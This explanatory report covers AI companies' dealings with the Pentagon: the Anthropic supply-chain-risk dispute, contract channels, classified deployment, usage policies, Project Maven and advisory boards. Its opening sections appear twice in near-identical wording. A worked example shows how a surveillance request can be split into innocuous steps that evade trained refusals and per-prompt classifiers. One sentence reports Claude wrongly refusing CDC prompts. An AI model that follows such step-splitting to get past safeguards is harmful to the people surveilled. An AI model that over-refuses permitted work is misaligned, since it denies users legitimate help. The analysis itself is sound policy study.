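# How AI companies deal with defence officials, and how company usage policies and safety commitments affect those dealings

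## Who deals with whom, and where limits on military use can sit

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys general-purpose AI models from a small number of frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models. These companies include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The law and the companies' supply terms both govern how the armed forces use the models. A company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its model. Some companies also name red lines, which are uses they will not permit for any customer, such as mass surveillance of their own country's people.

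Since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted its AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the company. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets the government exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems.

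Much of what outsiders know about these dealings comes from the lawsuits that followed, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes emails, meetings and technical arrangements that would normally stay private. Many of its technical facts come from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic in August 2026. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

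### The parties

On the company side, chief executives handle the terms that matter most. From December 2025 to March 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic traded emails and draft contract language with a senior Pentagon official. Policy staff sit in on the meetings, and engineers join once there is something to install. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal in which OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government users, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

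Secretary Pete Hegseth sets policy for the whole Pentagon. Amodei corresponded with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. His office's *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025) introduced him as the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Below him is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which writes AI strategy, builds shared infrastructure and spreads tools that work. Its head, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services, according to the office's *Leadership* page.

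That office used to report to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, who moved it under Michael's post in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), called this "an effective demotion", while supporters said it would connect research with deployment. The official who argued with Anthropic over limits therefore also oversaw the office responsible for getting AI adopted.

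The commands, the military headquarters that run operations, use the models but mostly do not negotiate over them, and often do not get them from the developer. A prime contractor holds the main contract with the Pentagon and brings in other firms' products, and a cloud company may host the result. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's remarks on troops who use ChatGPT and Grok inside Maven, a system supplied by the software firm Palantir. Anthropic's Claude had also reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and it was those partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A developer can therefore be two steps away from the person using its model. One of the Pentagon's later complaints against Anthropic concerned a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor.

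### The channels

| Channel | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (formal) | Pentagon contracting officers; the developer or a prime contractor | Binding terms: price, permitted uses, who runs the model |
| Advisory committee (formal) | Outside members, some of them from companies | Nothing by itself; officials may adopt its advice |
| Testimony (formal) | Executives or officials before Congress | Nothing directly; it can shape laws and budgets |
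| Meetings (informal) | Executives and senior officials | Agreement in principle, deadlines, threats |
| Emails (informal) | Negotiators | Draft wording, which binds once both sides sign |
| Briefings (informal) | Company staff and officials | What officials know of a model, and often whether they ask for it |
| Public statements (informal) | Anyone | Usually nothing; they put pressure on the other side |

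Informal channels can matter more than formal ones. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Briefings continued after relations broke down. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on its new Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access.

Most public statements by defence officials only put pressure on AI companies. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. But when Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, the California district court treated the post as a final agency action, an official decision that a company can challenge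 in court.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned a working group made up of AI companies, cloud providers, and Pentagon policy and operational staff.

### Other transaction agreements and classified networks

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook that fixes many terms in advance. An other transaction agreement is a binding contract that is exempt from most of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the word "agreement" only distinguishes it from ordinary procurement contracts. A Department of Defense (2024) presentation lists versions for research, prototypes and production.

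The prototype version matters most for AI, and the Pentagon used it for its 2025 contracts with frontier companies. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, an official guide for buyers, the Pentagon may award a prototype agreement if, for example, a firm from outside the traditional defence industry plays a significant part, or if sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. The statute that normally requires competition does not apply, but the guide urges buyers to compete the work where they can, because a successful prototype can lead to a production award without another competition. If a prototype will cost more than $500 million, a senior official must determine in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to critical national security objectives, according to the text of the law on GovInfo.

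Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract law, and that they wanted deals they could negotiate, revise and sign quickly. If most terms are negotiable, a company can ask for a limit on use, but the Pentagon can also insist on having none.

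A classified network is a government computer system kept apart from the public internet because it holds secret information. The Pentagon also runs AI on unclassified systems, chiefly a platform called GenAI.mil, and Vincent notes that suppliers and deployment methods differ between the two. AI needs official approval to run on either. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for what the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for cloud services that handle unclassified but sensitive material. Secret work requires more vetting, and the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

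On an ordinary commercial service, the developer can see much of how people use its model. Classified deployment, which means running the model on a classified network, can prevent this because users' prompts may be secret. The California district court found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was installed there.

### Usage policies and safety commitments

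A usage policy covers what customers do. A safety commitment is broader and sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for before release, and what test result (the release threshold) obliges it to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples. They deal mostly with dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The Pentagon is not a party to these commitments, so only the company can breach them, and the company can also rewrite them.

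The two overlap on whether a model is ready. Anthropic's usage policy rules out, among other things, "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI said it had at first stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Objections based on readiness weaken as models improve. Amodei's case against domestic surveillance rested more on the law, which he thought had not caught up with what AI makes possible, so better models would not resolve that concern.

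### Three places for a limit

A limit on military use can sit in the contract, in the model's training, or in software around the model. The California district court described all three kinds of limit for the commercial version of Claude and found them much reduced for Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

A contract term is a promise that the software does not enforce. The people who could notice a breach mostly work for the customer, such as the user, a supervisor or a Pentagon lawyer, and perhaps for the prime contractor. The developer finds out if one of them tells it. The Pentagon can stop the use at any time, but the developer can only act afterwards, by complaining, suing or ending the contract. If it sold through a prime contractor, its contract is with that contractor. I think such a promise still has some value, since large departments employ many people to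 keep them out of breach, but it depends on those people.

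## Who deals with whom, and where limits on military use can sit

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys general-purpose AI models from a small number of frontier AI companies. These companies, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, develop the most capable models. Both the law and the companies' supply terms govern how the armed forces use the models. A company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its model. Some companies also name red lines, which are uses they will not permit for any customer, such as mass surveillance of their own country's people.

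Since January 2026 the Pentagon has wanted its AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the company. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems.

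Much of what outsiders know about these dealings comes from the lawsuits that followed, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes emails, meetings and technical arrangements that would normally stay private. Many of its technical facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut. The court ruled mostly for Anthropic in August 2026. However, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

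### The parties

On the company side, chief executives negotiate the most important terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, exchanged emails and draft contract language with a senior Pentagon official from December 2025 to March 2026. Policy staff attend the meetings, and engineers join when there is a system to install. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal in which OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government users, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

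Secretary Pete Hegseth sets policy for the whole Pentagon. Amodei corresponded with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office's announcement, *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025), introduced him as the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Below Michael is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads on AI strategy, builds shared infrastructure and spreads tools that work. Its head, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services, according to the office's *Leadership* page.

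That office used to report to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, who moved it under Michael's post in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), called this "an effective demotion", while supporters said it would connect research with deployment. The move meant that Michael, who argued with Anthropic over limits on military use, also oversaw the office responsible for getting AI adopted.

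The commands, the military headquarters that run operations, use the models but mostly do not negotiate over them. They often get the models through other companies rather than directly from the developer. A prime contractor holds the main contract with the Pentagon and brings in other firms' products, and a cloud company may host the result. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported Michael's remarks on troops who use ChatGPT and Grok inside Maven, a system supplied by the software firm Palantir. Anthropic's Claude had also reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and it was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A developer can therefore be two steps removed from the user. One of the Pentagon's later complaints against Anthropic concerned a remark an Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor.

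### The channels

| Channel | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (formal) | Pentagon contracting officers; the developer or a prime contractor | Binding terms: price, permitted uses, who runs the model |
| Advisory committee (formal) | Outside members, some of them from companies | Nothing by itself; officials may adopt its advice |
| Testimony (formal) | Executives or officials before Congress | Nothing directly; it can shape laws and budgets |
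| Meetings (informal) | Executives and senior officials | Agreement in principle, deadlines, threats |
| Emails (informal) | Negotiators | Draft wording, which binds once both sides sign |
| Briefings (informal) | Company staff and officials | What officials know of a model, and often whether they ask for it |
| Public statements (informal) | Anyone | Usually nothing; they put pressure on the other side |

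Informal channels can matter more than formal ones. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Briefings continued even after relations broke down. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making its new Mythos model available outside the company in spring 2026, and it later gave government partners access.

Most public statements by defence officials only put pressure on companies. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. But when Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, the California district court treated the ban as a final agency action, an official decision that a company can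 challenge in court.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff.

### Other transaction agreements and classified networks

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook that fixes many terms in advance. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of these rules but is still a binding contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that the word "agreement" only distinguishes it from ordinary procurement contracts. A Department of Defense (2024) presentation lists versions for research, prototypes and production.

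The prototype version matters most for AI, and the Pentagon used it for its 2025 contracts with frontier companies. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, an official guide for buyers, the Pentagon may award a prototype agreement if, for example, a firm from outside the traditional defence industry takes a significant part, or if sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. The statute that normally requires competition does not apply, but the guide urges buyers to hold a competition where they can, because a prototype can lead to a production award without one. If a prototype will cost more than $500 million, the law, as published on GovInfo, requires a senior official to determine in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to critical national security objectives.

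Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract law, and that they wanted deals they could negotiate, revise and sign quickly. If most terms are negotiable, a company can ask for a limit on use, but the Pentagon can also insist on having none.

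A classified network is a computer system that the government keeps separate from the public internet because it holds secret information. The Pentagon also runs AI on unclassified systems, mainly a platform called GenAI.mil, and Vincent notes that suppliers and deployment methods differ between the two. Both require official approval. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified material. Classified work requires more, and the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

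AI developers can see much of how people use their models on ordinary commercial services. They may lose that visibility when a model runs on a classified network, because the prompts themselves may be secret. The California district court found that Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed there.

### Usage policies and safety commitments

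A usage policy covers what customers do, while a safety commitment is broader and covers what the developer does. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for before release, and what test result (the release threshold) obliges it to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety commitments, and deal mostly with dangers such as help in making biological weapons. Only the company can breach such a commitment, since the Pentagon never made it, and the company can also rewrite it.

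The two overlap on the question of whether a model is ready. Anthropic's usage policy rules out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI said it had at first stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Such objections weaken as models improve. Amodei's case against domestic surveillance rested more on his view that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, a problem that better models would not solve.

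### Three places for a limit

A limit on military use can sit in the contract, in the model's training, or in software around the model. The commercial version of Claude has all three, while Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has some of them in a reduced form.

A contract term is a promise that the software does not enforce. The people who could notice a breach mostly work for the customer, such as the user, a supervisor or a Pentagon lawyer, though perhaps the prime contractor's staff could too. The developer finds out if one of them talks. The Pentagon can stop the use at any time, but the developer can act only afterwards, by complaining, suing or ending the contract. If it sold through a prime contractor, its contract is with that contractor rather than the Pentagon. The promise probably still has some effect, because large departments employ many people to keep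 them from breaching contracts.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, a limit that applies at the moment of use without anyone having to step in. The user sees the refusal at once, but on a classified network the developer sees nothing. Models also sometimes refuse requests they should accept. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

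Limits trained into a model worry the Pentagon most, because a buyer cannot read them the way it reads written terms. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the government is concerned about undisclosed guardrails inside Anthropic's products. In a March 2026 memo, Michael called the model a "black box" that could hold "hidden biases or backdoors". The California district court found nothing in the record to support the concern about backdoors. It noted that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations. Those tests use prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with baselines and human answers. No finite set of prompts can rule out a rare behaviour, so Michael had a point about black boxes. But the government conceded that this problem applies to every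 supplier, and its case against Anthropic in particular rested on whether it could trust the company.

The software around a model, called the safety stack, includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that score requests and may flag or block them. How far this software can limit use depends on who runs it. On commercial Claude, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. OpenAI said that for its own classified work, the model stays in the cloud and OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself.

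### One request, followed through

Suppose the Pentagon has bought phone location data for an American town from a data broker. An analyst with the data asks a model to build a profile of each resident showing where they sleep, work and worship, and whom they meet.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would seem to cover the analyst's request, though no one at Anthropic would know about it. If the town were abroad, the ban would not apply, and the company's terms for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. A bare "any lawful use" clause would allow the request unless the law forbids it, and it is contested how far constitutional privacy protections cover data that anyone can buy. The terms OpenAI published on 28 February 2026 barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for argument about bought data. Two days later the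 company announced an addition that names "commercially acquired" personal information. The addition closely fits the analyst's request but covers only "deliberate" tracking. An analyst who profiled the town while looking for one foreign agent could argue that the tracking of its residents was not deliberate.

A model trained to avoid mass surveillance might well refuse the analyst's original request. It is much less likely to refuse to group the overnight positions in a table of device numbers and coordinates, because that is ordinary data work. A patient user can produce the profiles in ten such steps. Stricter training would make the model refuse more of these steps, but it would also make it refuse an officer who wants to know whether soldiers' own phones reveal the position of a base.

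A classifier that scored the whole session would have a better chance of detecting misuse than one that scored each prompt alone. On Claude Gov, the score would go into a record that Anthropic cannot open, and the work would continue unless someone in the government read the record and objected. If the developer ran the classifiers, it could block the session. Someone with a security clearance would still have to review the flag and decide, from a handful of prompts, whether the analyst was mapping a town or looking for one person in it.

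## 2017 to 2019: Project Maven and the first company limits on military work

In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone video. The company published its limits on military AI nine months later, after thousands of employees had objected to the project. Those limits covered what Google itself would design or deploy, unlike a usage policy, which governs what customers do with a product.

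### What Maven did and what Google supplied

Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017). He assigned a new team to automate part of the work of drone-video analysts, starting with the campaign against Islamic State. The team reported directly to him and had to deliver in 90-day sprints.

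American drones had recorded millions of hours of video, more than analysts could watch. To train software to help, people label objects in recorded footage, and engineers adjust a neural network until it finds the same kinds of object in new footage. The finished program marks what it detects, and an analyst checks the result. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the Project Maven team, described the plan to an industry audience, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The first version would cover 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work. He thought the Pentagon could build such a system only "with commercial partners alongside us".

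Google became one of those partners. It told Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, that it was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. Internal documents in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describe work closer to custom development than that statement suggested. Google's engineers kept improving the product with the military, including the analysts' interface, and in October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would test it.

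Google also said the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", which is hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose. Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon, but in the same talk he said that people and computers together would increase "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". An analyst who finds a truck sooner can also report its position sooner to whoever plans the strikes. Even if a person reviews the software's output before a weapon is used, that output can still help to choose the target.

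It is unknown whether Google had any contractual right to hold the Pentagon to non-offensive use. The Pentagon declared all 5,000 pages of Google's work on Maven exempt from public disclosure, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. The leaked emails show that Google, which worked through the contractor ECS Federal, did have a say over publicity. Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval.

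Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black, in her September 2017 email, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million, and mentioned a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the last figure as a forecast of Google's revenue, though Black's wording could equally mean the whole programme's budget. Black also valued the deal for what it might lead to. The Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification for cloud services, which she called "priceless", and she linked Maven to the Pentagon's plans to move its data to the cloud.

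### The staff letter

Many employees learned of the project in early 2018, when someone described it on an internal mailing list. About a week later, in March, Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's report. Google's managers had expected the news to get out. The previous September, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, had warned colleagues about headlines saying that Google was secretly building AI weapons, and Black had suggested announcing the deal "on our terms", but they never announced it.

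Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (text in IT-Online, 2018). By 4 April, more than 3,100 people had signed, including dozens of senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that by the start of June the count had passed 4,000 and at least a dozen people had resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, which also asked Google to keep the personal data it collects out of military use.

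Greene gave way on Friday 1 June, telling cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". People at the meeting said that she called the backlash bad for the company and explained that Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Those reasons concern reputation and timing, and don't amount to agreeing with the letter. Google worked on Maven for another nine months, to the end of the 18-month term, rather than cancelling the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported on the day of the announcement that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

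### The AI Principles

Google replied to the second request on 7 June 2018 by publishing its AI Principles. They consisted of seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people, and four kinds of application that the company would not "design or deploy".

| What Google ruled out | Wording that left room |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google could still proceed if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" |
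| Weapons and other technologies for injuring people | Injury, or directly facilitating it, had to be the "principal purpose or implementation" |
| Technologies for surveillance | Only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", which Google did not list |
| Technologies contrary to international law and human rights | The "purpose" had to contravene "widely accepted principles" |

Google also said that it would keep working with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The same day, Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would not support AI for "weaponized systems" and would pass up certain government contracts, but would otherwise do all it could for the military.

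Google's list of permitted work was as loose as its list of exclusions, and it gave the five areas only as examples. Cybersecurity can include breaking into an enemy's network as well as defending a hospital's, and training can include rehearsing an air strike as well as teaching first aid. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, which would probably have covered some of this work. Google instead banned work on weapons and closely related technology. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in the headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

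The Principles did not clearly rule out Maven, and a conscientious reviewer at Google could have approved or rejected it. The principal purpose of software that labels vehicles is to inform an analyst. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many people and decisions come between the label and the bomb, and on whether the reviewer considers the software alone or the campaign it serves. The surveillance clause would not obviously support an objection either, since armed forces routinely watch enemy fighters from the air.

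Loose wording had some merit, because Google expected the technology covered by its rules to change. Google told its reviewers to weigh, among other things, whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. A stricter text might have barred search-and-rescue software because somebody could adapt it to find targets. But the loose wording left each decision to Google, and the rules gave outsiders no way to challenge one. Google could also withdraw its pledge on weapons and surveillance at any time, and did so in February 2025.

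### JEDI, Amazon and Microsoft

Greene's division had also been pursuing a far larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), under which one company would host much of the Pentagon's data in its cloud. The contract could run for up to ten years and was worth up to $10 billion. Google dropped out on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. He added that Google would have bid for parts of it if the Pentagon had opened it to several vendors.

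These reasons are connected, because the sole host of a military's data cannot easily choose which of its projects to support, while one of several hosts can bid for the parts it is comfortable with. The certifications were also a serious obstacle by themselves, because Google had provisional approval for data of "moderate" sensitivity, and Firstpost noted that Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google was therefore poorly placed to win the contract it gave up, so JEDI is weak evidence that the Principles could cost the company money. The Pentagon told Congress it wanted a single winner because making several awards under existing law would be slow and could delay new capabilities for troops. It also said it expected to keep other cloud providers for specialised work.

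Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, took the opposite position a week later, on 15 October. He said the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned away from the Pentagon, according to CNN's *Jeff Bezos* (2018). Amazon's employees had complained about, among other things, the sale of its facial recognition system to police forces. Bezos answered that senior leaders sometimes have to make unpopular decisions, and that society would in time develop an "immune response" to bad uses of new technology.

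Microsoft employees published a letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI and objecting to "enhancing lethality". Brad Smith, the company's president, replied on 26 October in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), after the company had submitted its bid. He wanted the people who defend the United States to have the best technology, including Microsoft's, and acknowledged that AI raised new ethical and policy questions about weapons. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that he also said the company respected employees who might not want to work on certain projects. Engineers could therefore hope to avoid the work, but this did not limit what the Pentagon received.

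The Pentagon chose Microsoft about a year later. Litigation then delayed the project, and in July 2021 the Pentagon abandoned JEDI and looked for an alternative. Microsoft (2021) said it understood and supported the decision.

### The charge about China

Officials were polite at first when Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. A Pentagon spokeswoman told Reuters that the department valued its relationships with all the companies and universities on Maven, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Pichai went to the Pentagon at the end of September 2018 to ease tensions, a visit that Data Center Dynamics described as secret.

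Officials were much blunter at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 14 March 2019. Patrick Shanahan, the acting Secretary of Defense, had written in his testimony that some American companies voiced ethical concerns about working with the Pentagon while working in China. When asked which companies he meant, he named Google, according to Doubleday's *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD* (2019). Senator Josh Hawley then asked whether Google was refusing to work with its own military while doing work that at least indirectly benefited the Chinese government. The transcript is in the Office of Senator Hawley's *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019). Shanahan said he had not heard Google use the word "refuse", but he did see "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior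 military officer, called the help to China's military "more of a direct benefit".

President Trump repeated the accusation on Twitter that Saturday. Google replied the same day that it was not working with the Chinese military but was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare, according to Fox News' *Top US defense officials slam Google for its work with China*.

The reply fairly answered the claim that Google had abandoned its own military, since all three kinds of work were on the list of June 2018 and the Maven contract was only then running out. But it did not address Dunford's argument about China. His concern was that the Chinese state can take civilian technology from companies and universities and put it to military use, whatever the foreign partner intends. Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019) pointed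 out that he had stopped short of saying Google worked directly for the Chinese military. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, told IEEE Spectrum that there was no definitive evidence in open sources of this happening with Google's work. She thought the risk was real, because some of Google's current and potential partners, including Tsinghua University, took part in the state's programme for sharing technology with the military. But Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also ran research centres in China. Google probably drew more of the anger because it had been warier than some of its rivals about helping the US military.

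Pichai met Dunford and Trump in Washington on 27 March. Trump said afterwards that Pichai had declared himself "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military".

### Who took over the work

The protest ended Google's AI work on Maven, but not its involvement in the project. Shortly before the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over and run some of the workloads on ordinary Google Cloud computing, without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, and Walker described the transition as consistent with the AI Principles. The wording of the Principles gave him some support, since they dealt with AI, and renting out processors is not designing AI. But an employee who had signed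 the letter because of drone strikes might have seen little difference between designing AI for Maven and renting processors to it.

Investment was another way around limits on military work. In July 2019 The Intercept (2019) reported that start-ups backed by Google's Gradient Ventures fund were selling drone analysis to the Army and law enforcement. Google employees complained that this seemed to sidestep the company's promise to vet such work.

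Maven itself grew. The Pentagon added $100 million to its budget a month after the news of Google's part broke. Amazon's cloud had carried some of the workload since at least September 2017. The publisher's description of *Project Maven*, a 2026 history by Manson, credits the programme with bringing Amazon's and Microsoft's algorithms into use and speeding the growth of Palantir, which supplies the present system. All of the US military's commands now use it, according to The Wire China. The objections of Google's staff changed who did the work and made Google wary of defence projects for some years, but nothing here suggests that the military analysed less drone video as a result.

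The Pentagon depended on consumer technology firms and did not try to build everything itself, because private firms were developing most AI technology for civilian customers. According to Bowne, it came to accept that it could not compete in AI without significantly changing how it bought the technology. Shanahan's testimony suggests that it also began to worry that suppliers might be unwilling to do the work, apart from any concerns about their price or skill. On Maven that risk had proved manageable, since ECS Federal had several subcontractors and Google gave nine months' notice.

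Google also changed how its employees could organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company afterwards cracked down on internal communication, closing its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. News of Maven had first spread on a mailing list.

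## From 2016: advisory boards and the Pentagon's own AI principles

While Google employees were protesting Maven, Eric Schmidt, the company's former chief executive, chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on technology. He was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, when the board proposed ethical principles for military AI in October 2019, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019). The Pentagon adopted a version of them four months later and added them to its rules on autonomous weapons in 2023.

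### How an advisory committee works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most boards of outsiders that advise the US government. One example is the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which the Pentagon created in 2026 by merging two older boards.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, takes part at nearly every stage. According to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), he asks the board's staff and senior officials for names, then reviews a shortlist with the Secretary's liaison to the White House. Lawyers check the list before the Secretary or Deputy Secretary makes the appointments. Members serve terms of one to four years, but their appointments must be renewed every year. Under the board's *Charter* (2026), they study only the questions that the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or Michael gives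 them in writing. Their advice goes back through Michael, and officials are free to ignore it.

Most outside members become special government employees, who count as part-time officials under federal ethics law. They are unpaid, apart from travel costs, and must complete ethics training and any required financial disclosure. The Pentagon does not normally appoint anyone to represent an organisation, so executives on the board formally speak only for themselves. The board may not advise on individual purchases.

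A criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. But ethics regulations let committee members advise on general policy that affects their employer only as one of a class of firms. A cloud executive can therefore advise the Pentagon to move its data to the cloud, but can't help it choose between bids. The exemption doesn't cover shares that a member owns in the employer.

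Committees must announce their meetings and open them to the public unless a legal exception applies, such as secrecy. How much the public sees varies a lot. In October 2022 the Defense Innovation Board met privately for almost four hours and then publicly, online, for one, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board, Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). Its successor closed all three days of a meeting in May 2026 because secret and non-secret material were too intertwined to discuss separately, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). That reason is believable, since the meeting was about a missile test range in the Pacific.

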